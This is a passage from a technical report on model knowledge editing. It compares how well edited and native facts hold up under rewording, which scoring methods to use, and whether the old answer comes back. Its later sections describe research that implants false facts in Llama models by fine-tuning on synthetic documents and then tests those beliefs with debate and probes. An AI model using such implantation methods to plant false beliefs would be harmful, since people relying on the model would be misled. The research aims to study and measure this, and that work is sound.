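|---|---|---|
| The claim marked as true or false | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| The claim negated | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| The claim joined to another by "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| The claim joined to another by "or" | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model made about as many errors on "not", "and" and "or" with its native facts as with the edited ones. The results after editing, seen alone, might therefore wrongly suggest that the new facts had failed to spread to related sentences. Hase and colleagues note that the model had memorized many sentences with these words, apparently without learning what the words mean.

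By contrast, the error rose by 0.12 on sentences that mark a claim as true or false. In one example, the editor changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates was educated to San Salvador University. The model then gave that university a high probability when completing the plain sentence, but not when judging whether the same claim was true. "It is true that she studied there" is effectively a paraphrase of "she studied there", so the edit worsened the model's inconsistency under rewording, though most of the error was present before the edit.

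The results for dependent facts look much more damaging. In the invented world, studying at San Salvador University changes Coates's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this change. Across all edits where a dependent fact should have changed in this way, the model's accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%. Facts about other people and places were almost unaffected.

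However, these two percentages measure different abilities. The training text stated people's occupations as well as their schools, so the unedited model could reach 97% by memorizing both. After an edit, no text stated the new occupation, so the model had to infer it. The fall to 1% shows that the edit did not trigger that inference, but the 97% is not evidence that the model could make such inferences about its native facts.

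The expected answers also follow from an unusual rule that a person's occupation in this world depends on their school, so an ideal reasoner who learns of a different school should revise the occupation too. But someone who had read in one place that Coates was a producer and in another that she went to a certain school would have little reason to doubt her occupation on learning that the school was wrong.

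### Scoring the answers that a model writes

The high paraphrase scores on CounterFact come from comparing two probabilities, whereas a user sees only the text that the model writes.

Pohl and colleagues scored the same 2,048 CounterFact records in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the old and new objects, checked whether each token of the expected answer was the model's top prediction, and searched 20 tokens of generated text for the expected answer. They edited 16 facts at a time and averaged the scores over base prompts, paraphrases and neighbors. One of the editing methods was MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert thousands of facts by changing several layers.

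| Version of GPT-J | Expected object more probable (%) | Expected tokens predicted (%) | Answer found in generated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| New facts placed in the prompt | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |

MEMIT was the best method when the score used only two probabilities, but the worst of the editing methods when the model had to predict each token. The choice of score can therefore determine which editing method appears best.

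The stricter scores were lower for the unedited model as well. On base prompts and paraphrases, the expected answer is the false object, which an unedited model is unlikely to produce. Its score should therefore come mostly from the neighbors, which are native facts, and it fell from 61.4% to 20.0% in generated text. MEMIT's advantage over the unedited model was about the same by all three methods, at 25, 22 and 26 percentage points. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, it was 18, 13 and 18 points. Low scores in generated text are thus partly a result of the test, and unedited facts would also score low.

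Searching for a matching word is imperfect too. Asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model wrote about his career in parliament and then wrongly stated that he was born in Rome. The search counted this answer as correct because Rome was the expected workplace. Such accidental matches became more common as answers got longer.

### Where edits lose points in free text

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, looked more closely at why edits do worse in free text. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of each. For example, "To whom was Grete Stern married?" becomes "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" They used each edit to correct a wrong answer from the model, so the score on base prompts before editing was zero.

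The usual way of scoring an edit is generous. The tester supplies each correct token before checking the next one. If a model fails to produce "Horacio", the tester inserts it and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". The tester also cuts off the answer at the length of the correct one and gives partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues used a more realistic procedure, in which the model received task instructions, wrote its own answer and stopped without being cut off. Another language model then judged whether the answer was right.

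They compared the two procedures for six editing methods on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. These are the averages.

| Dataset | Base prompts: usual score (%) | Base prompts: free text (%) | Paraphrases: usual score (%) | Paraphrases: free text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

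Paraphrase scores did not stay high in free text, but scores on the base prompts fell even further. On QAEdit, the difference between the two shrank from 18 percentage points to 4. Rewording therefore does not explain most of what the edits lost in free text.

The averages include two methods, GRACE and WISE, that almost always failed in free text, so their scores could hardly fall further on paraphrases. The effect of rewording is clearer with ROME. Its free-text scores on QAEdit base prompts were 29 to 37 points lower than its usual scores, depending on the model. Rewording the prompts lowered both scores by similar amounts, 11 to 21 points for the usual score and 12 to 17 in free text.

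Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. After an edit about the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on 3,000 QAEdit questions. With no instructions before the question, ROME's answers on Llama-3-8B were right 95.4% of the time when the testers cut them off at the correct length, and 47.8% when they ran until the model stopped. With instructions, the figures were 78.3% and 55.6%.

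A right answer followed by a wrong one is a failure for someone using the model. But it is weaker evidence about whether the new fact is tied to one wording, because the model did retrieve the fact.

The instructions themselves caused a smaller loss. Adding them before the question lowered ROME's score on the usual measure from 98.5% to 93.0%. It lowered the score of GRACE, which stores its edits outside the model's original weights and applies them only to inputs that resemble the edited one, from 99.8% to 41.2%. Yang and colleagues point out that instructions usually improve the answers of the unedited Llama-3-8B. On this test, edited facts are therefore more fragile than native ones in a way that comparing base prompts with paraphrases would not reveal.

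On CounterFact, ROME's paraphrase score for the three newer models was between 42% and 47% by the usual token-matching method and between 42% and 49% in free text. These scores are roughly half ROME's earlier score of 96.4%, which came from comparing two objects. Even the generous token-matching method is stricter than that comparison, because the new object must rank above every possible alternative. The scoring may not account for the whole difference, though, since the new study tested different models than Meng and colleagues did and used a corrected version of ROME.

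### Paraphrases the model could already answer

A paraphrase score after an edit can also be misleadingly high, because the model may have known the answer before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that unedited Llama2-7B already scored 37.5% on zsRE and 61.4% on another editing dataset, WikiBio. Constrained fine-tuning raised the WikiBio score to 66.7%, a gain of only 5.3 percentage points.

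To avoid this, the team built HalluEditBench from questions that each model got wrong. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions, asked Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to answer them, and kept about 2,000 wrong answers for each model, so all three started at 0% on the base prompts. Fine-tuning with a method that had scored nearly 100% on the older datasets corrected only about 60% of the mistakes in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

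GPT-4o then wrote other questions about each fact, including rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and questions whose answer is the subject instead of the object. The unedited models got some of these right, even though they had failed every base prompt. They could have guessed the yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, but they also answered some of the plain rewordings correctly.

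If a model's answers vary with the wording (native inconsistency), some of the facts chosen for editing because one wording failed will be facts that another wording would have retrieved. The model may then answer a paraphrase correctly after an edit even if the edit contributed nothing, so the score before editing has to be subtracted from the score after it.

After that subtraction, most of the editing methods raised the scores on these additional questions only slightly, and some lowered them. GRACE was among the best at correcting the base prompts, but it made the models worse at every other type of question. The only method that clearly did better was stating the new fact in the prompt, which doesn't change the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that success on the base prompt poorly predicts success on other questions.

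The HalluEditBench result is more pessimistic than the comparison on CounterFact, where ROME's edits survived rewording about as well as native facts could have. On HalluEditBench, editing sometimes made a model fail questions that the unedited model answered correctly, so native inconsistency can't explain those failures.

### A newer method with the same gap

More recent methods score very well on CounterFact's paraphrases, but the same gap appears when the edited models have to answer in free text. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited two models that, like BERT, fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In these models, the internal pattern that retrieves a fact depends on the wording of the relation as well as on the subject, so an edit fitted to one sentence may not work for another.

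Their editor starts from one statement of the new fact and hides different parts of it, including some of the words that express the relation. It then searches for a single change that works for all these versions. On CounterFact, this raised the paraphrase score of Dream-7B from 72.1% to 99.2% and that of LLaDA-8B from 53.7% to 67.9%. This supports the idea that edits often fail under rewording because they were fitted to too narrow a range of wordings.

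Guo and colleagues also tested the method on 2,272 QAEdit questions that each model had answered wrongly before editing. Dream-7B gave exactly the right answer to 23.8% of the original questions and 20.2% of the reworded ones. LLaDA-8B did so for 17.6% and 12.6%. With partly correct answers also counted, Dream-7B reached 44.6% and 39.3%.

As with ROME, most of the failures had already occurred on the original questions. Those questions were harder than usual because the editor worked from a statement and the test used a question, so even the "original" wording had not been used in the edit. The two datasets also contain different facts, so scoring alone does not explain the drop from 99.2% to 20.2%.

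### Free-text retention compared with native facts

The limits on retention are much looser for free text than for CounterFact, where they were tight enough to support a clear conclusion. Llama-3-8B edited with ROME answered 69.1% of QAEdit's original questions correctly and 57.0% of the reworded ones. By the same formula, it kept between 38% and 82% of its correct answers when the wording changed.

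In *Hallucination-R1*, the closely related Llama-3.1-8B kept about 65% of its correct native answers under one paraphrase, which is near the middle of that range. The paraphrases in that study were deliberately difficult, so native facts would probably do better on QAEdit's plainer ones. ROME's edits could still be less stable than native facts or about equally stable. Recording whether each question passed under both wordings, instead of only the two averages, would replace the range with a single figure.

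## Choosing comparable facts and a common score

Even an exact retention figure for ROME on QAEdit would not be fairly comparable with the results for native facts in *Hallucination-R1*, because the two studies used different questions, paraphrases and grading. The native facts used as a baseline have to be put through the same test as the edited facts. The tester also has to decide which native facts to include, and that choice can reverse the conclusion.

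### Four possible yardsticks

The most direct comparison is with the same fact before the edit. A tester asks the unedited model where Gazi University has its headquarters, using every wording, and counts how often it answers Ankara. After the edit changes the answer to Glasgow, the tester repeats the questions and counts how often the model gives the new answer. The subject, relation and wordings stay the same, so an obscure subject or a clumsy paraphrase affects both results. However, only the new answer has to displace one the model learned in pretraining.

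This comparison also works only if the model knew the original fact. If an edit corrects a mistake, the test before the edit measures how consistently the model was wrong. *SUIT* (2025), which presents an editing method, used only the CounterFact records for which the unedited model generated the true answer. It couldn't filter zsRE this way because the model rarely generated the answer given in the dataset.

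Another option is to use other facts the model knows, with the same relation and subjects of similar popularity. For Gazi University, these could be the headquarters of other universities that are about as well known. This controls for the difficulty of the relation and works even for edits about subjects the model has never encountered. But popularity is only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training, and *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorization, points out that this is very difficult to count. Most of the native facts also have no former answer that the model might still give.

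Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used a comparison of this kind to test whether later training erodes edited facts faster than native ones. They chose 50 CounterFact facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, all of which GPT-2 XL already answered correctly. Before the edits, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.407 in one group and 0.409 in the other. But the groups had no relations in common, so one may have contained harder relations. The probabilities also no longer matched after the edits, because ROME raised those of the new answers above 99%.

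In the same experiment, the edits alone reduced the share of native facts that the model got right from 100% to around 80%, before any further training. A tester who measures native facts only in the edited model may therefore set the baseline too low, which makes the edits look better.

Injecting facts during pretraining lets researchers know how a model was exposed to them. Chang and colleagues did this with 120 passages about invented subjects, so they knew how often and in which wordings OLMo was trained on each one. Few developers besides OLMo's publish what such an experiment needs. Chang and colleagues also measured probabilities, which don't convert into a share of retained answers.

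A more serious problem is that the experimenter chooses how varied the passages are. That choice greatly affected accuracy on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how much paraphrasing helps. A tester with enough control over the training text could make this standard almost as strict or as lenient as they liked.

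The remaining option is to insert a true fact the model doesn't know, using the same method as for the false one. A difference between the two then suggests that the content of the edit matters, for instance because the false fact contradicts something the model already knew. This comparison can't reveal a weakness in the method, since such a weakness would affect both facts.

Slocum and colleagues used a version of this control. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and collected another 20 facts that they did not implant. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. The classifier became better at identifying some of the implanted false facts when they left the implanted true facts out of its training. It was probably detecting, in part, that a fact had come from synthetic documents, whether or not the fact was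 true.

It is hard to establish that a model doesn't know a true fact. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) trained models on facts from PopQA and used subjects left out of that training as a control, but it does not claim that the models lacked the facts beforehand, because PopQA is older than their training cutoffs. True facts are also likely to seem more plausible to a model. In Slocum and colleagues' tests of 24 false facts, the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well implanting worked, on most measures. The true and false facts should therefore start with similar probabilities.

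Facts the model already knows make the best general baseline if they have the same relation and similar popularity as the edited facts, provided the tester measures them before editing. Edits that insert true facts can then help explain why false edits score below that baseline. Suppose the model keeps 85% of its answers when questions about known facts are reworded, 80% for true edits and 60% for false edits. The editing method would account for about 5 points of the 25-point gap between known facts and false edits, and the content of the false edits would account for the other 20.

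### Why the relation has to match

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large's consistency on ParaRel averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between relations. For example, it was 92% consistent for capitals and 44% for owners.

Suppose someone edits a language model's facts about the capitals of 100 countries, and the new answers reach 70% consistency. That is 9 points above the average for native facts but 22 points below the score for native capitals.

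If a set of edits covers several relations, the baseline should have the same mix. Let wᵣ be the share of edits that use relation r, and Nᵣ the native score for that relation. The baseline is then

N = Σ wᵣNᵣ.

For a set with equal numbers of capitals and owners, this gives 68%.

Facts that share a relation can still differ. A model can copy some answers from the question, such as the maker of the Nokia N9, and it recalls facts about popular subjects more reliably.

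### Deciding which facts a model knows

Building a baseline of known facts requires a way to identify which facts the model knows, and the available methods often disagree. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge. One uses the probability of the answer, another uses the model's own confidence rating, and a third trains a classifier on the model's internal activity. The other three have the model check its answer, have it say whether it needs more information, or add "none of the above" to the options. Each method yields a judgment of whether the model knows the answer.

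With Mistral-7B, confidence ratings and the "none of the above" method agreed on only 7% of questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, even with the same questions and prompts. They agreed on 54% of questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

With only two possible verdicts, two methods choosing at random would agree about half the time. Agreement of 7% means one method accepted most of the questions the other rejected. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to very different rejection rates. They also found that the procedure for choosing a cutoff sometimes produced values as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01. The methods may therefore agree better about which facts a model knows best than about where to set the cutoff for knowing a fact.

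Individual methods were also unstable. When the researchers shuffled the answer options on MMLU, the method that asks Mistral-7B to check its answer gave verdicts that had an overlap score of only 0.46 with its earlier ones, where 1 would mean identical verdicts. But its overall score for detecting gaps stayed almost the same when the prompt was slightly changed. So two samples of "known" facts can appear equally good but contain quite different facts. The study used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether open questions have the same problem.

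Simple cutoffs can also be hard to apply. Wen and Zhang counted a fact as known if the right answer's probability was at least 0.1 higher than that of the next most likely answer. Their worked example, the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, would fail this test because GPT-2 XL gave Microsoft a probability of 0.258 and Nokia 0.201, a difference of only 0.057.

Mistakes in selection can move the baseline in either direction. Suppose a tester keeps every fact that a model gets right on one prompt, and a fifth of these are lucky guesses. If the model keeps 95% of its answers on the facts it knows and 20% on the guesses, measured retention is 80%. An edit with 80% retention would then look normal, although it falls well short of the 95% for known facts. But if the tester requires correct answers under several wordings, the selection will exclude facts that the model knows but can't always retrieve,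 and the baseline will be too high. In the extreme case, selecting only facts that the model gets right on the test paraphrases guarantees native retention of 100%.

A tester can calculate the baseline both ways and report the range. Either way, the test should not include the wordings used to select the facts.

The wordings used for editing should not appear there either. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a system that stores facts about individual users as small edits. When the researchers wrote each of four facts into the model with one wording, it answered half of 20 paraphrases correctly, compared with all 20 when they used every paraphrase to make the edits. With one wording, success depended on whether a paraphrase ended in the same words as the original. For example, an edit made with "my favorite spice is" did not carry over to "I love the spice". Both groups of facts therefore need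 paraphrases that differ from their base prompts by similar amounts.

### Excess loss and the ratio of retentions

Once the facts and paraphrases match, the comparison is simple. Let R_N be the retention of native facts and R_E the retention of edited facts. Then

excess loss = R_N − R_E

and

retention ratio = R_E/R_N.

If native retention is 90% and edited retention is 72%, the excess loss is 18 percentage points, so edited facts fail on 18 more rewordings per 100 than native facts do. The ratio of edited to native retention is 0.80. If the figures are 50% and 40%, the ratio is still 0.80, but the excess loss is only 10 points. A negative excess loss, or a ratio above 1, means that edited facts keep their answers more often than native ones.

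The ratio of edited to native retention can hide a large difference in failure rates when both retention rates are high. If native retention is 99% and edited retention is 95%, the ratio is 0.96, but the edited facts fail five times as often. When native retention is very low, small errors in measuring it change the ratio a lot. Reporting both retention rates alongside the two summaries avoids these problems.

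Each rate has to come from individual facts, because dividing an average paraphrase score by an average efficacy score can give an impossible result. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that SERAC, a method that stores edits outside the model, scored 20 on base prompts and 27 on paraphrases. Dividing these scores would give a retention of 135%, but retention can't exceed 100% because it counts paraphrases only for edits that succeeded on their base prompts.

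An evaluation should still report efficacy, because a method could succeed on only one edit in ten and retain all of those successful edits. When only averages are available, as in the CounterFact results, they can at best bound the excess loss. For constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, the bounds are 19 and 49 points.

The number of facts also limits the precision of a comparison. With 50 edited facts, 100 native facts, one paraphrase for each and retention near 80% in both groups, the margin of error on the excess loss is about 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 500 facts in each group. Adding facts helps more than adding paraphrases per fact, because a model's failures tend to cluster on particular facts, as they did in *Hallucination-R1*.

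### Why pairwise consistency is a poor score for edits

A tester can't replace either retention rate with ParaRel's consistency score, which counts matching pairs of answers. Suppose an edited model gives the new answer with probability q under each wording, independently of the others. Its retention is q, but its consistency score is q² if all the wrong answers differ, because two answers then match only when both are the new answer.

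If every wrong answer is instead the answer the model gave before the edit, two failures also match each other. The consistency score becomes

q² + (1 − q)².

| Retention (%) | Consistency if all misses differ (%) | Consistency if all misses are the old answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 68 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 | 4 | 68 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

At 50% retention, the consistency score is 25% if no two misses match and 50% if every miss returns to the old answer. Real misses will usually fall between these extremes. If q is retention and s is the chance that two misses match, the score is q² + s(1 − q)². When every miss returns to the old answer, retention of 20% and 80% both give 68%, so an edit that usually reverts can score as well as one that usually works.

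These formulas assume that every fact has the same q. If half the edits always work and half never do, retention and consistency are both 50%, even when all the misses differ.

Mixing the two scales can make a weak edit look good. Under the assumptions in the table, 70% retention corresponds to a consistency of only 49% to 58%. Comparing that 70% with BERT-large's average of 61% would make the edits look steadier than native facts, even though they would score lower on the same scale. One solution is to count a pair only if both answers are the target, so that old answers add nothing to the score. Hagström and colleagues did this in their stricter measure for ParaRel*.

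### One scoring rule for both groups

The usual CounterFact score is also difficult to apply fairly. *MetaKE* (2026), an editing method, still uses it, counting an edit as a success when the new object is more probable than the old one. A native fact has no old object, so the tester must choose a rival for it. A model that has never associated Gazi University with Scotland easily ranks Ankara above Glasgow as the university's location. After an edit that changes the location to Glasgow, the model must rank Glasgow above Ankara, which may still have considerable support from pretraining.

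Scoring the text that a model writes avoids the need for a rival answer, but the scoring rule can still treat edited and native facts differently. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the first 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. This catches models that give the new answer and then return to the old one. The rule would be more lenient for a native fact, which has no old answer. A fairer rule would reject any output that contradicts the target answer, whether the fact is edited or native.

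A language model can apply such a rule. Pohl and colleagues had two models judge CounterFact answers that people had also rated. The better judge, Qwen2.5-32B, agreed with people on 95.5% of the answers, compared with 91.7% for a text search for the expected answer. The researchers told the judges to assume that the edited answer was correct. Otherwise, a judge might mark Glasgow wrong because the university is really in Ankara. The sample was small, and they recommend further testing.

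### Checking that the new answer stays in its place

A model that answers "Glasgow" to every question would score perfectly on both retention and consistency. One version of MEND came close to doing this on CounterFact. Specificity therefore has to appear beside both scores.

Training on synthetic documents can cause a milder form of this problem. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how an ALS drug called Relyvrio won approval. In one of their examples, the model mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. This counts against specificity even if the answer is true, because the unedited model would have been less likely to bring up the drug.

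Neighbor prompts alone are not enough to test whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. The study that included the SERAC comparison also tested an editing system that activates whenever a prompt contains the edited subject's name. On 100 CounterFact edits, it activated for every paraphrase and only 0.2% of neighbor prompts, and it scored 100 on efficacy, paraphrases and specificity. CounterFact's neighbors have different subjects, so these scores don't show whether the system would also change other answers about the same subject, such as when Gazi University was founded.

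von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, use a wider set of controls. Their benchmark asks one language model to change another by editing its weights. One task changes Canada's prime minister from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney. The controls for tasks of this type cover other facts about the subject, facts about similar subjects and unrelated uses of the words in the answer. Only controls that the unedited model answered correctly count, so an edit doesn't lose points for mistakes the model already made.

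Their score multiplies improvement on the target questions by the share of these controls that stay correct:

score = max(0, (e − b)/(1 − b)) × r.

Here b and e are the shares of target questions the model gets right before and after editing, and r is the share of controls it keeps. One editor, GLM 5.3, kept all 2,288 controls, but its correct targets fell from 104 to 85 out of 551. An editor can therefore have perfect specificity when its edits fail, just as it can have perfect retention when an answer spreads everywhere. A combined score is useful for ranking, but separate scores show which kind of failure occurred.

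If the model gives too few of a dataset's listed answers, the tester can use the approach from *SUIT* and check whether the model's own earlier answers stay the same.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is this report's own proposal.

1. Choose native facts with the same mix of relations as the edits and subjects of similar popularity. Exclude facts whose answers the model could copy from the question, unless the edits allow this too.
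2. Calculate the baseline once with facts the model gets right on the base prompt, and again with facts it also gets right under at least two other wordings. Report both results.
3. Fix the test paraphrases before editing. Use the same ones for both groups, and keep them out of the editing and selection.
4. Test native facts in the unedited model, then test them again after the edits to detect damage.
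5. Grade every written answer by one rule, and record whether each miss is the old answer or something else.
6. Report efficacy, both retention rates, the excess loss and the ratio. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole facts, not individual paraphrases.
7. Report specificity separately for other facts about the same subject, facts about similar subjects, and unrelated prompts.
8. If edited facts do worse than the baseline, insert true but apparently unknown facts by the same method, with similar starting probabilities, to estimate how much of the gap comes from the method.

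## Whether edited and native facts fail in the same way

Retention doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose an edit moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and the model gives the new answer for seven of ten rewordings. On the other three, it might answer "Ankara" every time, which would be *reversion* to its answer before the edit. Or it might name Istanbul, Edinburgh and Izmir, which would be scattered errors. A native fact could also fail on three of ten rewordings, with errors that either repeat or scatter.

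### Why reversion is hard to interpret

If an edit had removed every link between Gazi University and Ankara, the model would not be especially likely to name Ankara when it failed to give the new answer. Repeated returns to Ankara therefore suggest that the old fact is still in the network, competing with the new one. If the wrong answers vary instead, this suggests that neither fact is easy to retrieve with that wording.

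But Ankara is the capital of Turkey, so a model might give that answer for any Turkish institution. A tester could check this by asking the unedited model about invented Turkish universities. If it places half of them in Ankara, reversion to Ankara is weak evidence that the model still stores Gazi University's location.

Native errors can repeat too, as when BERT-large kept predicting Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger. A native fact can also have a strong competing answer when the training text contradicts itself.

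A fair comparison therefore needs a rival answer for each native fact, such as the model's second most probable answer to the base prompt. The tester should choose the rival before looking at the errors. If the rival were defined as the most common wrong answer, a fact with only one miss would always have that miss match its rival. Suppose 60% of the misses on edited facts are the old answer. If 55% of the misses on native facts are the chosen rival, edited facts are failing in much the same way as native ones. If the native figure is 10%, the old answer probably influences the model more than an ordinary rival does.

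### Reversion and its opposite in edited models

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edits that pass the usual tests but revert when other text comes before the prompt. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct using CounterFact records whose original facts the model knew, and placed one of three prefixes before the base prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question containing it. In one example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the prefix "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" brings back the old answer.

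The table shows how often the old answer was the model's top prediction after each prefix. The paraphrase scores are for the cases with the Wikipedia prefix.

| Method | Paraphrase score (%) | Reversion after summary (%) | Reversion after repetition (%) | Reversion after question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81 | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 65 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 95 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
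| MEMIT | 94 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 84 | 73 | 68 | 35 |

ROME did much better than MEND on paraphrases, but its edits reverted more often after these prefixes. The percentages don't estimate how often edits revert in general, because the researchers built the dataset from cases in which edits had reverted.

When the old answer became more probable than the new one, it was usually also the model's top prediction. With AlphaEdit and the Wikipedia summary, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 73.6% of cases and was the top prediction in 72.5%.

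To find out where the old answer came from, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. In the early layers, the prefix weakened the new answer at the last piece of the subject's name, but the old answer didn't overtake it until later layers, at the end of the prompt. They traced this to certain attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward layers, so they leave these heads unchanged.

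This is evidence that an edit can leave a route to the old answer intact. But all three prefixes bring up the old answer, so attention heads could instead be copying it from the prefix. A prefix about a third answer would help separate the two explanations. If a summary of Istanbul made the model place Gazi University in Istanbul just as often, copying could explain the failures even if the model had not kept the old fact.

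*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that when later training erased an edit, models often moved to a more common word of a similar type instead of returning to the original answer. In one case, an edit had changed an answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and after further training the model answered "London". The paper bases this finding on examples examined by hand, so it doesn't show how common each outcome is.

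An edit can also be too strong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated queries. If an edit had made "English" the answer to a query, the models still tended to answer "English" when the query was negated and that answer was wrong. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), GPT-J wrongly gave the edit's new object in more than half of the test cases when the edited subject appeared in the context. On one task, after ROME edits, the new object had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the correct answer.

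Some of these failures also occur with native facts. Hase and colleagues found that their small model handled "not" about equally badly before and after editing, and BERT-large tended to repeat a few common answers regardless of the subject. Editing adds an unusual version of this problem, in which the model repeats the newly inserted answer for other subjects.

### Twenty-four false facts in Llama 3.3 70B

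Slocum and colleagues went beyond rewording and tested whether models use an implanted fact, defend it and represent it internally as true. They implanted 24 false facts of four levels of plausibility, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

- Nine were egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.
- Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
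- Five concerned events before the model's training data ended. In one, Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they had really rejected.
- Five concerned later events, about which the model had no contrary information.

The team compared three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description of each false world into single-sentence claims and edited those claims into the model. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used the procedure described earlier.

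AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it links a short subject to a short object, while these facts were whole stories. The claims either left out context or became too long for the method to handle well, and using more paraphrases of each claim did not reliably help. AlphaEdit's poor results don't show that a simple edit, such as a new birthplace, is equally shallow.

#### Indirect use

One set of tests gave models tasks in which the false fact was relevant but not mentioned. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, the tasks were to write smart-oven code, give advice on safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Models that were given the false fact in a prompt or trained on synthetic documents generally used it, though less so when it was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use it.

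The team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, the documents were just paraphrases of the original description. More varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly increased indirect use. Two edits can therefore do equally well on paraphrases but differ in how much the model uses the new fact indirectly.

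#### Scrutiny and debate

The researchers also told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. When asked about the Kansas vote, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result. Models trained on documents also held to most of their implanted facts through a four-turn debate against another language model, while prompted models often gave theirs up.

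Tests of six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, found no consistent decline in belief as reasoning grew longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

Egregiously false facts were less robust. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text stating that law, it identified the law as false. Testing with ordinary paraphrases could easily miss this inconsistency.

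#### Internal representations

The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. For claims implanted through prompting or synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. So at least by this measure, the original fact did not remain marked as true alongside its replacement.

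A harder test used Llama 3.1 8B, with the 20 false and 20 true implanted facts and 20 untouched ones mentioned earlier. The team trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe correctly classified most of the implanted false facts as false, but failed on all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe can tell edited facts from native ones even if the model believes both. When the researchers analyzed what a similar probe responded to, they found features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also one for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

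*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* looked for disbelief more directly in Qwen3-8B. It used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as the model answered. These words appeared no more strongly for facts implanted with synthetic documents than for true facts the model recalled honestly. The lens still detected falsity in the same models for false claims that were not in their training. This supports the view that a fact can carry traces of its training without the model treating it as false.

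### Missing controls and discarded answers

Unlike these probing results, the behavioral tests by Slocum and colleagues mostly don't compare implanted facts with true ones. The researchers ask the unedited model the same questions and record how often it agrees with the false claim. This shows how much the method changed, but not how often a model would keep to a native fact under the same treatment. To measure that, a tester could start with a fact the unedited model knows, such as that cakes bake at 350°F, argue for 450°F over four turns, and count how often the model ends up agreeing.

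In one experiment that comes close to such a control, models used a web search tool in a fictional setting. Models with implanted facts often gave them up when the search returned a detailed account of the truth, but the unedited model also often gave up the truth when the search returned a detailed account of the false world. The two effects were about the same size for most types of fact. Without the unedited model for comparison, the first effect would have looked like a weakness specific to implanted facts.

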